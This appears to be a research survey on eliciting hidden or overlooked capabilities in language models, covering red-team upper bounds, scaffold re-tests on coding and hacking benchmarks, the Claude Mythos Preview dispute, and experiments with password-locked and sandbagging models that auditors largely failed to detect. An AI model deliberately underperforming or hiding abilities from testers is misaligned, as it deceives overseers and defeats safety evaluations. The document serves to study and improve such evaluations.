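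The variety of users probably matters more than their number. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* reaches a similar conclusion about software. If its theory is correct, twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. An AI developer could therefore recruit testers from many occupations, or give each team a different kind of task, before paying one team to work longer.

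### Who notices, and who looks hard

A fuzzer detects crashes automatically, but a user may see a model do something remarkable and not realise it, or realise it and tell no one. Suppose that one in a thousand people who encounter the one-in-100,000 behaviour recognise and report it. At ten million conversations a day, users will encounter it about 100 times a day, but the first report will take ten days on average. The discovery lag then depends less on how often the behaviour occurs than on how obvious it is.

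Calculator hacking is an example of a behavior that is common but easy to overlook. At the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4, it would happen about 3,500 times in ten million conversations. But a user who asks for a sum and gets the right answer has little reason to wonder which tool the model used. OpenAI counts these cases with an automated grader that can read the model's reasoning, which users can't see in full.

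Most users also don't push models very hard. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, January 2026) uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI tools can do and how a typical person uses them. Its best-known figure is that power users use seven times more "thinking capabilities" than typical users. The figure compares the monthly reasoning tokens generated for two ChatGPT Plus subscribers, one at the 95th percentile and one at the median. Some of the difference comes from power users sending more messages, and the ratio per message is almost three.

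This measures the model's effort and doesn't show that the heavier users got better answers or discovered anything. The overhang also differs from the elicitation gap, because it concerns abilities that OpenAI already knows about and most customers haven't tried. OpenAI had a reason to emphasise unused potential, since it published the figures in a document encouraging governments to adopt its products. Still, its other figures also suggest that some customers leave abilities unused. Among people who used the business version of ChatGPT at least monthly, 14% had never used its reasoning and 19% had never used data analysis.

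ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, but clearly far fewer might stumble on a difficult ability. The comparison leaves out subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan and programmers using the API, who probably include many of the most determined searchers. It also shows that the average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus subscriber, or about twice as many as a power user. If only intensive use mattered, OpenAI's staff would be well placed to find what its customers find.

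### Whether a test can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue that current kinds of tests cannot put an upper bound on a model's capability, however much work goes into them, and that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best elicitation method. They add that a model can learn from its context, so it might narrowly fail every part of a dangerous task in testing and then acquire the missing skills from documents a user supplies. Fine-tuning, often the testers' strongest tool, doesn't remove the problem, because it needs training examples and nobody can provide examples of a type of attack that hasn't been invented yet.

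Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* starts from nearly the opposite position, defining a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound, though only on a particular risk in a particular deployment. The developer uses a red team, a group of testers who play the attackers it is worried about. If the red team is at least as dangerous as those attackers and can't cause the harm, the attackers can't either. Whether this works depends on how the two groups compare in labour and skill. For instance, a red team of 100 full-time contractors would outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and its members would probably be more skilled.

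Redwood Research accepts that no red team can stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community", which may keep improving the methods for years. It proposes treating the deployment as fixed for a limited period, testing against existing methods, and testing again as they improve. The red team can read the same published research as terrorists, so it should stay ahead of them. This approach works only while the model remains on the developer's servers.

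Let E(A, t) be the set of methods available to a group A at time t. Barnett and Thiergart are concerned with the highest s(e) over every feasible method, including those that nobody has invented, and no finite test can bound that value. Redwood Research is concerned with the highest s(e) over E(A, t) for a named group and a short period, which a test can bound if the red team's methods include all of the group's. Barnett and Thiergart accept that such a bound is possible in principle for human misuse but think current tests fall well short of it.

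The bound holds only for a limited time, partly because users publish new methods. If a hobbyist posts the right prompt on a forum, a lone attacker can simply copy it. From that day E(A, t) contains a method that the red team hasn't tried, and the team can't rely on its old result until it has repeated its tests. A red team that reads the forums every week will spend less time with an outdated result than one that waits for the next model, though an attacker may still have a method that never appeared in public. Comparing headcounts may also overstate how much the red team has searched, because 100 contractors with the same background don't amount to 100 independent searches.

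Redwood Research has doubts about using training to elicit a model's abilities, mainly when the model might be holding back. If a developer has only ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five, the model might underperform on just one of those it never trained on. Training a model to imitate people may also hide what it can do. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to copy the experts might have done worse. Redwood Research calls how well elicitation works "a messy empirical question". Researchers can study it by hiding a known ability in a model and seeing whether testers recover it.

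Anyone who relied on this kind of bound in an inability argument would have to state which attackers the argument covers and the date of the last test. They would also need someone to watch for new methods, with the authority to restrict the model when one appeared.

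## Re-tests: what later methods get from the same model

Testers can use only the methods that exist at the time of the test. Researchers can find out how much this limits the results by re-testing the same model with newer methods. In re-tests on SWE-bench, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 2.7% to 28.3% as people built better scaffolds. Other re-tests cover general agent tasks and computer security.

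### Measuring a method in units of training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed post-training enhancements and sorted them into five classes. The enhancements are hard to compare because a ten-point gain on a mathematics test may mean much more or much less than a ten-point gain on a general knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore asked how much more training computation ("compute") a model would have needed to improve by the same amount without the enhancement.

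Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model of the same family needs compute C′ to reach that score without it. The compute-equivalent gain is

C′/C.

For example, Google trained two PaLM models, with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much compute. On the GSM8K school math problems, using chain-of-thought prompting with the smaller model raised the score more than switching to the larger model did. The compute-equivalent gain on that test was about 9.

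| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9 on school math | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on short programs | About 80 times |
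| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on school math | 200 times |
| Training data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on two easier tests, over 67 on two harder ones | Unchanged |

Most of the estimates were above 5, and many were above 20. When an enhancement needed fine-tuning, this typically used less than 1% of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4's training compute at about $50 million, 0.01% of which is $5,000. Far more people can afford to improve a model this way than to train one.

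The estimates are rough, and several are probably too high. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They relied on papers that introduced new techniques, whose authors had an incentive to choose flattering tests. When a benchmark offered several pairs of models to compare, Davidson's team usually kept the pair with the largest gain. The ratio can also be huge because extra training does little for a particular score, which is the main reason one calculation gave a gain of 1,200,000 for a combination of two enhancements on competition mathematics.

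Another flaw in the PaLM example is that the 540-billion-parameter model was trained on too little text for its size, which made it easy to outperform. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, chain-of-thought prompting improved results on seven tests only as much as using 1.2 to 2 times the training compute would have, and an eighth test gave a meaningless result. Most of the newer tests involved less mathematics, which also helps to explain the lower figures.

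Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when several enhancements are used on the same task. A prompt with a gain of 9 and a rating model with a gain of 26 would then probably give less than their product, 234, when combined. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* tried to predict future improvements from such figures but concluded that the data were insufficient. It recommended experiments on how well enhancements combine, and on benchmarks for dangerous abilities.

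These numbers are now mostly of historical interest because they come from models from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since made reasoning and tool use part of ordinary training.

### How much METR could add to GPT-4

METR ran its own experiment and published the results in March 2024. It gave several GPT-4 agents 195 tasks, including writing programs, repairing servers and answering science questions.

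| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Base GPT-4 in a simple scaffold | 5% |
| GPT-4 as updated in June 2023, same scaffold | 30% |
| The same updated model with METR's best tools and prompts | 38% |

In the last version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a copy that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings chose among them.

OpenAI's post-training made about as much difference as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR's own improvements added only eight points, which was not statistically significant. A tester with an unfinished model may therefore miss more capabilities than one with the finished model and a plain scaffold. This supports OpenAI's admission that ARC needed to test the final version of GPT-4.

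Both gains are uncertain. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so 5% probably understates what that model could do. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed a limited kind of training. The tasks also weren't especially dangerous, and OpenAI may have left more room for improvement on tasks that are.

A newer scaffold doesn't always help. AutoGPT and a LangChain agent did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold when running the same model.

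Critics had wondered whether METR's general-purpose scaffolds understated what models could do in Claude Code and Codex, the commercial coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much effort into. In February 2026, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* compared the scaffolds with these agents by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when a model completes it about half the time.

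Neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly outperformed METR's own setups. METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how often chance might reverse the ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5%.

Judging by the transcripts, one reason may be that people usually supervise these products, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a poor plan, or used up a limited number of queries on a script that didn't print the answers. METR also tried quadrupling Claude Code's computation budget, but this barely changed the result.

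METR's comparison of scaffolds is good evidence that it wasn't missing much by ignoring the commercial agents available at the time. It is weaker evidence about the elicitation gap, which depends on later methods, because the scaffolds came from the same period and had much in common.

### What reasoning training added

A much larger improvement came six months after METR's GPT-4 experiment, when OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, estimates the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed to match it. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's models and estimated a gain of roughly nine times on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

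Across several mathematics and science tests and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central figure of about 10. Results for Anthropic's models were similar, with the new training and the extra thinking time after each question contributing about equally.

The wide range is appropriate because companies don't disclose which model they started from. Epoch AI had to guess that o1 came from GPT-4o, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was largely Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Its calculation also ignored other improvements made over the same period.

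Reasoning training changes a model's parameters, so by Li and Liu's distinction some of the gain may be a created ability. Users of GPT-4o couldn't have done this training themselves, because OpenAI never released the parameters. With an open-weight model, however, outsiders could overturn the results of even a thorough test from early 2024 once DeepSeek published its training method in January 2025.

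The benefit also varied by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and GeoBench, which tests how well models identify where a photograph was taken, showed very little. That is surprising given how much attention o3 received for locating photographs. Its image and search tools probably helped, but earlier models may already have had some of the skill that impressed o3's users.

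### Cybersecurity tests that people tried again

The largest jumps in published scores come from computer security. In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2 and concluded from the low scores that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, thought the test made the tasks unrealistically hard because it gave the model an entire source file and required an immediate answer, with no written reasoning. GPT-3 had failed at arithmetic under much the same restriction four years earlier.

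Glazunov and Brand's scaffold, Naptime, let the model reason, browse the code, run Python, watch the program in a debugger and check whether an attack had worked. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows (flaws that let too much data spill into neighbouring memory) from 5% to 71%, as mentioned earlier. Twenty attempts with the original prompt raised the score only to 20%, all of it partial credit, so extra attempts alone would not have revealed the ability.

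The gain was smaller on a second set of problems, in which the model had to make a program crash. After Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut from some of these problems, GPT-4 Turbo scored 12% on its first attempt with the original prompt and 32% with Naptime. But the original prompt scored 26% once they installed a tool that detects memory errors more reliably, so about two-thirds of the apparent gain came from better detection of the model's successes. Naptime's advantage was clearer when the model had twenty attempts. It scored 55%, compared with 32% for the original prompt with the better detector.

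Naptime also did little for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak model, which went from 2% to 4% on buffer overflows. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 26% in twenty attempts, then 72% when Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability, an instruction missing from the original benchmark.

Glazunov and Brand warned that these small, self-contained problems were much easier than real security research, where the hard part is often knowing where to look. But later that year, Google Project Zero (2024) announced that Big Sleep, Naptime's successor, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The developers fixed it the day they received the report.

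Palisade Research found a similar problem with InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag exercises for high-school students. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compares Palisade's score of 95% with the 29% that Google DeepMind had reported. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the method, because DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 and Palisade used newer OpenAI models.

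A fairer comparison uses GPT-4o in both set-ups. It solved 50% of the exercises within ten attempts in the old set-up and 92% within five attempts in the new one. The new set-up gave the model more hacking tools, a full record of its earlier actions and up to 30 turns instead of 10. It also prompted the model to plan and to reason before each action. No single change explains the result. When Turtayev and colleagues undid the changes one at a time in their best agent, it still solved at least 85% of the exercises.

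| Test | Model | Earlier method | Later method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 2, buffer overflows | GPT-4 Turbo | 5%, one attempt | 71%, one attempt | Glazunov and Brand |
| CyberSecEval 2, memory corruption without the shortcut | GPT-4 Turbo | 12%, one attempt | 32%, one attempt | Glazunov and Brand |
| InterCode-CTF | GPT-4o | 50%, ten attempts | 92%, five attempts | Turtayev and colleagues |

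Some of the InterCode-CTF answers may have been in the models' training data. An agent occasionally submitted the answer to a different exercise. When Turtayev and colleagues told it to give answers without solving anything, it got nine right, mostly on easy exercises. Memorised answers can't account for the whole rise in score, since GPT-4o had the same training in both set-ups.

These cases also show that a safety margin can compensate for an unreliable test method, but not for one that makes success almost impossible. Davidson and colleagues describe a rule that Anthropic adopted in 2023, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and reached the threshold for concern if it passed half the tasks. With the old method, GPT-4o solved 30% of the InterCode-CTF exercises in a single attempt and half of them at least once in ten attempts. A rule like Anthropic's might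 therefore have flagged the model before anyone built the better scaffold. The rule would have failed on the buffer overflows, where GPT-4 Turbo never fully solved a problem with the original prompt, however often Glazunov and Brand tried.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. The company said the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, some decades old, in major operating systems and browsers. It gave a group of organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software first.

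Within two days AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix vulnerabilities, argued that far smaller models could do much of the same analysis. AISLE's system works with models from many companies, so it had a commercial interest in showing that the system matters more than the model. But if AISLE was right, people could already have found many of these flaws with models that had been available to download for months.

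Stanislav Fort describes AISLE's tests in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. The main test used a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased. Fort gave eight models only the function that contained the flaw and asked them to assess the code. All eight found it. The smallest model used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

AISLE's models had a lot of help. They received the function on its own, while Mythos Preview had to find it in a huge body of code. One reader quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared their task to telling a needle from a single straw, when Mythos had searched the haystack. Fort also told the models that the function handled credentials arriving over a network and that a certain length came from the incoming packet. The flaw was a buffer overflow, which happens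 when a program trusts a length like that, so the hint pointed towards the answer.

After a reader pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired code, Fort tested six models three times on each version. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code but also reported one in 12 of the 18 on the repaired code.

A false-alarm rate that high would make a search almost useless. Suppose one function in a thousand has a serious flaw, and a model flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones. It will raise 667 alarms for each real flaw, so picking an alarm at random is barely better than picking a function at random. Ordinary code probably causes fewer false alarms than a function that recently contained a flaw, and GPT-OSS-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, raised none in its three runs. But the eight-out-of-eight result means little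 unless the false alarms are reported with it.

The models differed more clearly on a subtler flaw, which had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. GPT-OSS-120b identified the full sequence of errors, another model identified part of it, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as safe. Yet GPT-OSS-120b failed a simple exercise that a smaller model passed. Fort concludes that ability in this field is "jagged", with no model best at everything.

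In AISLE's tests, the models' answers described how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and some included ways around a limit on the size of the attack code. Nobody ran these suggestions, so the tests did not show that any of the models could build a working attack. Fort acknowledges that the tests don't show open models discovering and exploiting the flaw from start to finish.

A more relevant test would put an older model in a good scaffold and let it search. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions*, the security engineer Niels Provos did something close to this, using a scaffold around Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both already released, to replicate findings like those of Mythos. This is better evidence of untapped ability in released models than AISLE's test on an isolated function. But replicating a published finding is easier than making it, because the searcher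 knows there is something to find.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates finding flaws from exploiting them. For exploitation, it combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic's tests found that earlier models could rarely turn a flaw into an attack that ran code of the attacker's choice, while Mythos Preview often could. Some sceptics concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good, relying partly on scores from an early version of Mythos Preview. ARC's trial of GPT-4 had also used an early version of the model.

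The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 average. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked data-transfer program, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

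Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them may mainly be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. The two abilities are connected, since a model that can write a working exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

The dispute therefore supports only the claim that several older models could recognise serious flaws when shown the right code and, with a good scaffold, could probably have found new ones before April 2026. Nobody has shown that those models could also have built the attacks. Measuring how much of the jump came from elicitation would require giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same scaffold, budget and code, containing flaws that neither the testers nor the public knew about.

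### How published studies describe their methods

Re-tests like these depend on knowing what the first testers did, and academic papers often omit this. *Frontier Lag*, an audit by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text it covered, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. The figure for abstracts was 2.2%. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test, though companies often change a model without changing its name.

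Many of the papers also tested models that were well behind the best available. The audit measured the gap on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time of the test, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

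The headline figure depends heavily on guesses about when researchers ran their tests. In the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a score on the index, the median distance was only 3.52 points. Those papers may also be more careful than average in other ways, so the figure for the whole literature could lie anywhere between 3.52 points and the headline figure.

About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, though the researchers had tested particular models. The audit gives an invented example in which a study of GPT-4o mini, with no reasoning or tools, becomes a headline that AI fails at medical diagnosis. A reader couldn't tell from the headline that a better model or method might have succeeded.

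Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies, so their audit can't measure the elicitation gap. They acknowledge that an old model or a missing detail doesn't make a finding wrong. The audit also cites METR for the claim that differences in elicitation matter much more than differences between model versions, but METR's March 2024 results don't support a claim that strong.

### Whether the gap has shrunk since GPT-4

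The LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that companies move on to the next model before they understand the current one, and so leave many abilities undiscovered. Some researchers think this gap is now smaller because developers do much of the eliciting themselves during training. The first commenter on the post guesses that the gap has shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning should bring out most of what a model can do on the kinds of task used in training, at least with a similar amount of computation.

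METR's results fit this argument. Its work on GPT-4 added little to what OpenAI's training had achieved, and two years later an elaborate commercial scaffold did no better than a simple loop. Another commenter points out that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a command line, compared with 74% in a fuller set-up. A better scaffold had helped GPT-4 Turbo much more, raising its score from 11.0% to 28.3%.

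The contrast is smaller when the gains are measured as a share of failures. GPT-4 Turbo with a command line failed on 89% of the problems, and the better scaffold eliminated about a fifth of those failures. Claude Opus 4 failed on 33%, and the fuller set-up also eliminated about a fifth. The two comparisons use different scaffolds and probably different versions of the benchmark, so the match may be a coincidence. But when a model already solves most of a benchmark, the gap in percentage points has to be small, even if better methods help as much as before.

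Measuring the gap soon after a release also tends to make it look small, because testers can use only the methods available then. In March 2024 METR tentatively concluded that it wasn't easy to make a competently trained model dramatically more capable, although it expected considerable room for improvement to remain. The training method behind o1 appeared that September. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, who otherwise doubted that better scaffolds would achieve much, accepted reasoning models as evidence that post-training had left a good deal of capability unused. Turtayev and colleagues' result with GPT-4o suggests the same, since OpenAI had trained that model extensively to follow instructions and use tools.

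A commenter proposed testing more directly whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's with the best possible elicitation, but nobody in the discussion had done so. The person who thought the gap had shrunk guessed that very heavy spending on computation might be worth 6 to 12 months of progress. That would be at least comparable to the seven-month lead that Epoch AI measured for Mythos Preview, so even the optimistic view allows for a substantial gap. Open-weight models would suit this test best because their developers can't withdraw them.

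For now, the claim is much more convincing for programming and similar work, where a computer can check the answer and companies have trained their models hard, than it is elsewhere. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop, the company thought many of the model's mistakes came from a lack of suitable prompts and business tools. The LessWrong commenter who expects a smaller gap also thinks that models may still be under-elicited on messy tasks, and that a moderate amount of work could make them considerably more helpful to someone developing a biological weapon.

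That commenter suggests assuming that a model could do such tasks as well as it does the tasks it was trained on. This may be a reasonable precaution, but nobody knows how closely performance on the two kinds of task corresponds. Another participant objects that elicitation may become less effective as models grow more capable, and that testers might not notice, because a model that is holding back can look like one that was badly prompted.

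## Controlled experiments: planted abilities, open contests and automated search

A re-test shows what a newer method can get from a model, but an even better method might get more. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability in a model themselves. They then know what a perfect method would find, so they can measure how much of it each method misses.

### Abilities behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* because researchers knew of too few natural cases of failed elicitation to study them systematically. Their models do a task well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't.

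To make a password-locked model, experimenters fine-tune a strong model on a mixture of its own answers and those of a weak model. For programming, the strong model was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and the weak one was the much smaller Pythia-1B. The strong model learns to give its own answer when a problem includes the password and to imitate the weak model otherwise. The experimenters then try to recover the ability without using the password.

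The score with the password gives them a target that testers of an ordinary model never have. The share of the hidden ability that method e recovers is

R(e) = (s(e) − s_locked) / (s_password − s_locked).

If a model scores 10% when locked, 50% with the password and 40% after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning has recovered 75% of what was hidden.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on programming, competition mathematics, explaining faults in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then fine-tuned the models on demonstrations, which are problems paired with good answers. On the three tasks that need long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a model learns less from a one-letter answer than from a page of code. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked the other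 areas, and training could even unlock abilities that had different passwords.

Models recovered less of their hidden ability when the demonstrations were poor. Those trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often did much worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude, so those results may have been too low for the same reason. Demonstrations from a subject outside the locked set also recovered little of the hidden ability, although the lock had spread to such subjects.

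Testers can sometimes recognise a good answer but not write one. To study this case, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model attempt 640 problems, fine-tuned it on its best 64 answers, and repeated the process up to 50 times. This recovered most of the ability in programming and fault-finding. It worked poorly in mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B solves so few problems that there is hardly anything to reward. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a round of 640 has about a 6% chance of containing a success. Testers would face the same difficulty with an ability that exceeds their own, because they couldn't write demonstrations for the model to learn from.

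### The Elicitation Game and two re-tests

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering on models with hidden abilities. Activation steering alters a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the prompt or parameters. Some of the models also had a second mechanism for hiding abilities, circuit-breaking, which reroutes the internal activity every time the model computes a token.

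*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that Hofstätter and colleagues could recover abilities on multiple-choice questions with either prompting or fine-tuning, that only fine-tuning worked for writing code, and that steering failed. Hofstätter's team recommended fine-tuning. Two teams have since experimented on the same kinds of locked model, and each disputes part of this ranking.

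Le and colleagues argue that the earlier steering failed because it pushed the model's activity in the right direction without controlling how far. They compare activity in the locked and unlocked states to find a direction v that separates them, then replace the activity h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v + t*v,

where t* is the position along v when the model is unlocked. In one small model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked one +68. The ability stayed hidden until the position had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then came back abruptly. Setting the position to zero therefore recovered only 26% of the gap. Setting it to t* recovered 99% and 94% on two Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, though only 44% on a Gemma model.

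This shows that steering can work, but it is of limited use to a tester. For the password-locked models, Le and colleagues found t* by recording the model's activity with the password in the prompt, and a tester who had the password wouldn't need to steer. The direction for one kind of lock also didn't work on another, so a tester would need a few examples of the model showing its ability and some idea of how the ability was hidden. The method failed on circuit-broken models.

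Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) ran the other re-test, in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information between positions in the text. Without using the password, the researchers looked for heads whose activity is normally linked to that of other heads but becomes less so when the model underperforms, then trained small adjustments to those heads. The table gives each method's accuracy on "base" Mistral models and on "instruct" ones, which have been trained to follow instructions.

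| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
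| Adjusting selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the password-locked models, simple prompting beat ordinary fine-tuning by 18 to 34 percentage points, which seems to conflict with the advice to rely on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have had too few demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions, while Niyigaba and colleagues used as few as four in some of their other experiments. Fine-tuning results also varied greatly from run to run. Still, a team that used fine-tuning but not prompting would have badly underestimated the first two models. No method came first in every column, so a test team should try several and report the highest score.

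### Telling a hidden ability from a missing one

In all these experiments the testers knew that the model was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) withheld that information from its testers. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (underperformed on purpose) unless they received a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team. The blue team had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

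The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It correctly classified one of the five models, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models as sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Training on a single correct demonstration from the relevant test nevertheless restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. But it also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been. This ambiguity matters when investigating deception, but the higher score is useful either way for learning what a model can do.

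One demonstration may be enough to bring out a hidden ability, but testers have to know which task to take it from. When Taylor and colleagues trained a model on tasks where it wasn't underperforming, its hidden ability stayed hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen much the same with subjects outside the locked set.

### How far a planted ability resembles an overlooked one

Some of the abilities that users found look like locked ones. The game notation that got gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to play good chess worked rather like a password, and Greenblatt and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the password in their experiments with a difference in format. Testers might have uncovered a chat model's chess ability years earlier by fine-tuning it on a few recorded games.

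A planted ability is probably easier to recover than most natural ones. The experimenters have usually trained the model recently to do the task well, and a simple rule hides that ability. Even without the password, the model has learned to make a poor attempt at the task, which gives reinforcement learning something to build on. Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether the lock was superficial by training tiny models that were locked from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many demonstrations, but still not many.

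Their experiments also cover only abilities that some prompt could bring out, so they don't measure what a scaffold could add. And testers prepare demonstrations only for abilities they have thought of. Few thought to test whether a model could name the writer of a passage, for instance, though they could easily have collected passages by known authors.

### Contests with prizes

A developer or tester can also recruit outsiders to search for abilities instead of waiting for the public to find them. Petrov and Volkov tried this in two open hacking contests in March 2025, described in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025). Both work at Palisade Research, which had earlier re-tested GPT-4o.

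The first contest offered $7,500 in prizes and gave entrants 48 hours to solve 20 capture-the-flag challenges. Of 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one challenge, and six of those were AI teams, including Palisade's own.

| Agent | First contest, out of 20 | Second contest, out of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| CAI, an outside team | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade, using Claude Code | 19 | 5 |
| FCT and Imperturbable, outside teams | 19 each | Did not enter |
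| Cyagent, an outside team | 18 | Did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity, an outside team | 14 | Did not enter |
| Palisade, using its earlier research agent | 14 | 2 |

Palisade had chosen challenges expecting an AI to solve about half of them. The best outside agents solved five more than Palisade's research agent, but so did off-the-shelf Claude Code with a suitable prompt from Palisade. The leaders left only one challenge unsolved, so the contest couldn't show whether any outsider had a better method than prompting Claude Code.

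The second contest was harder, and 8,129 human teams registered. CAI came 859th and solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent, partly because about two-thirds of the challenges required contact with an outside machine and Palisade hadn't designed its set-up for that. An in-house team can easily overlook such a limitation when all its tests run locally. But these results rank whole agents, so they don't measure the elicitation gap for any one model.

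The $7,500 prize fund, which Petrov and Volkov present as a bargain, did not cover most of the labour. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their agent, so even the entire fund would have paid them only $15 an hour. Imperturbable's entrant spent 17 hours and solved as many challenges as CAI in the first contest. The contests also drew few outside AI teams, with five in the first and one in the second. Palisade had invited nine security startups, expecting them to want the publicity, but none accepted.

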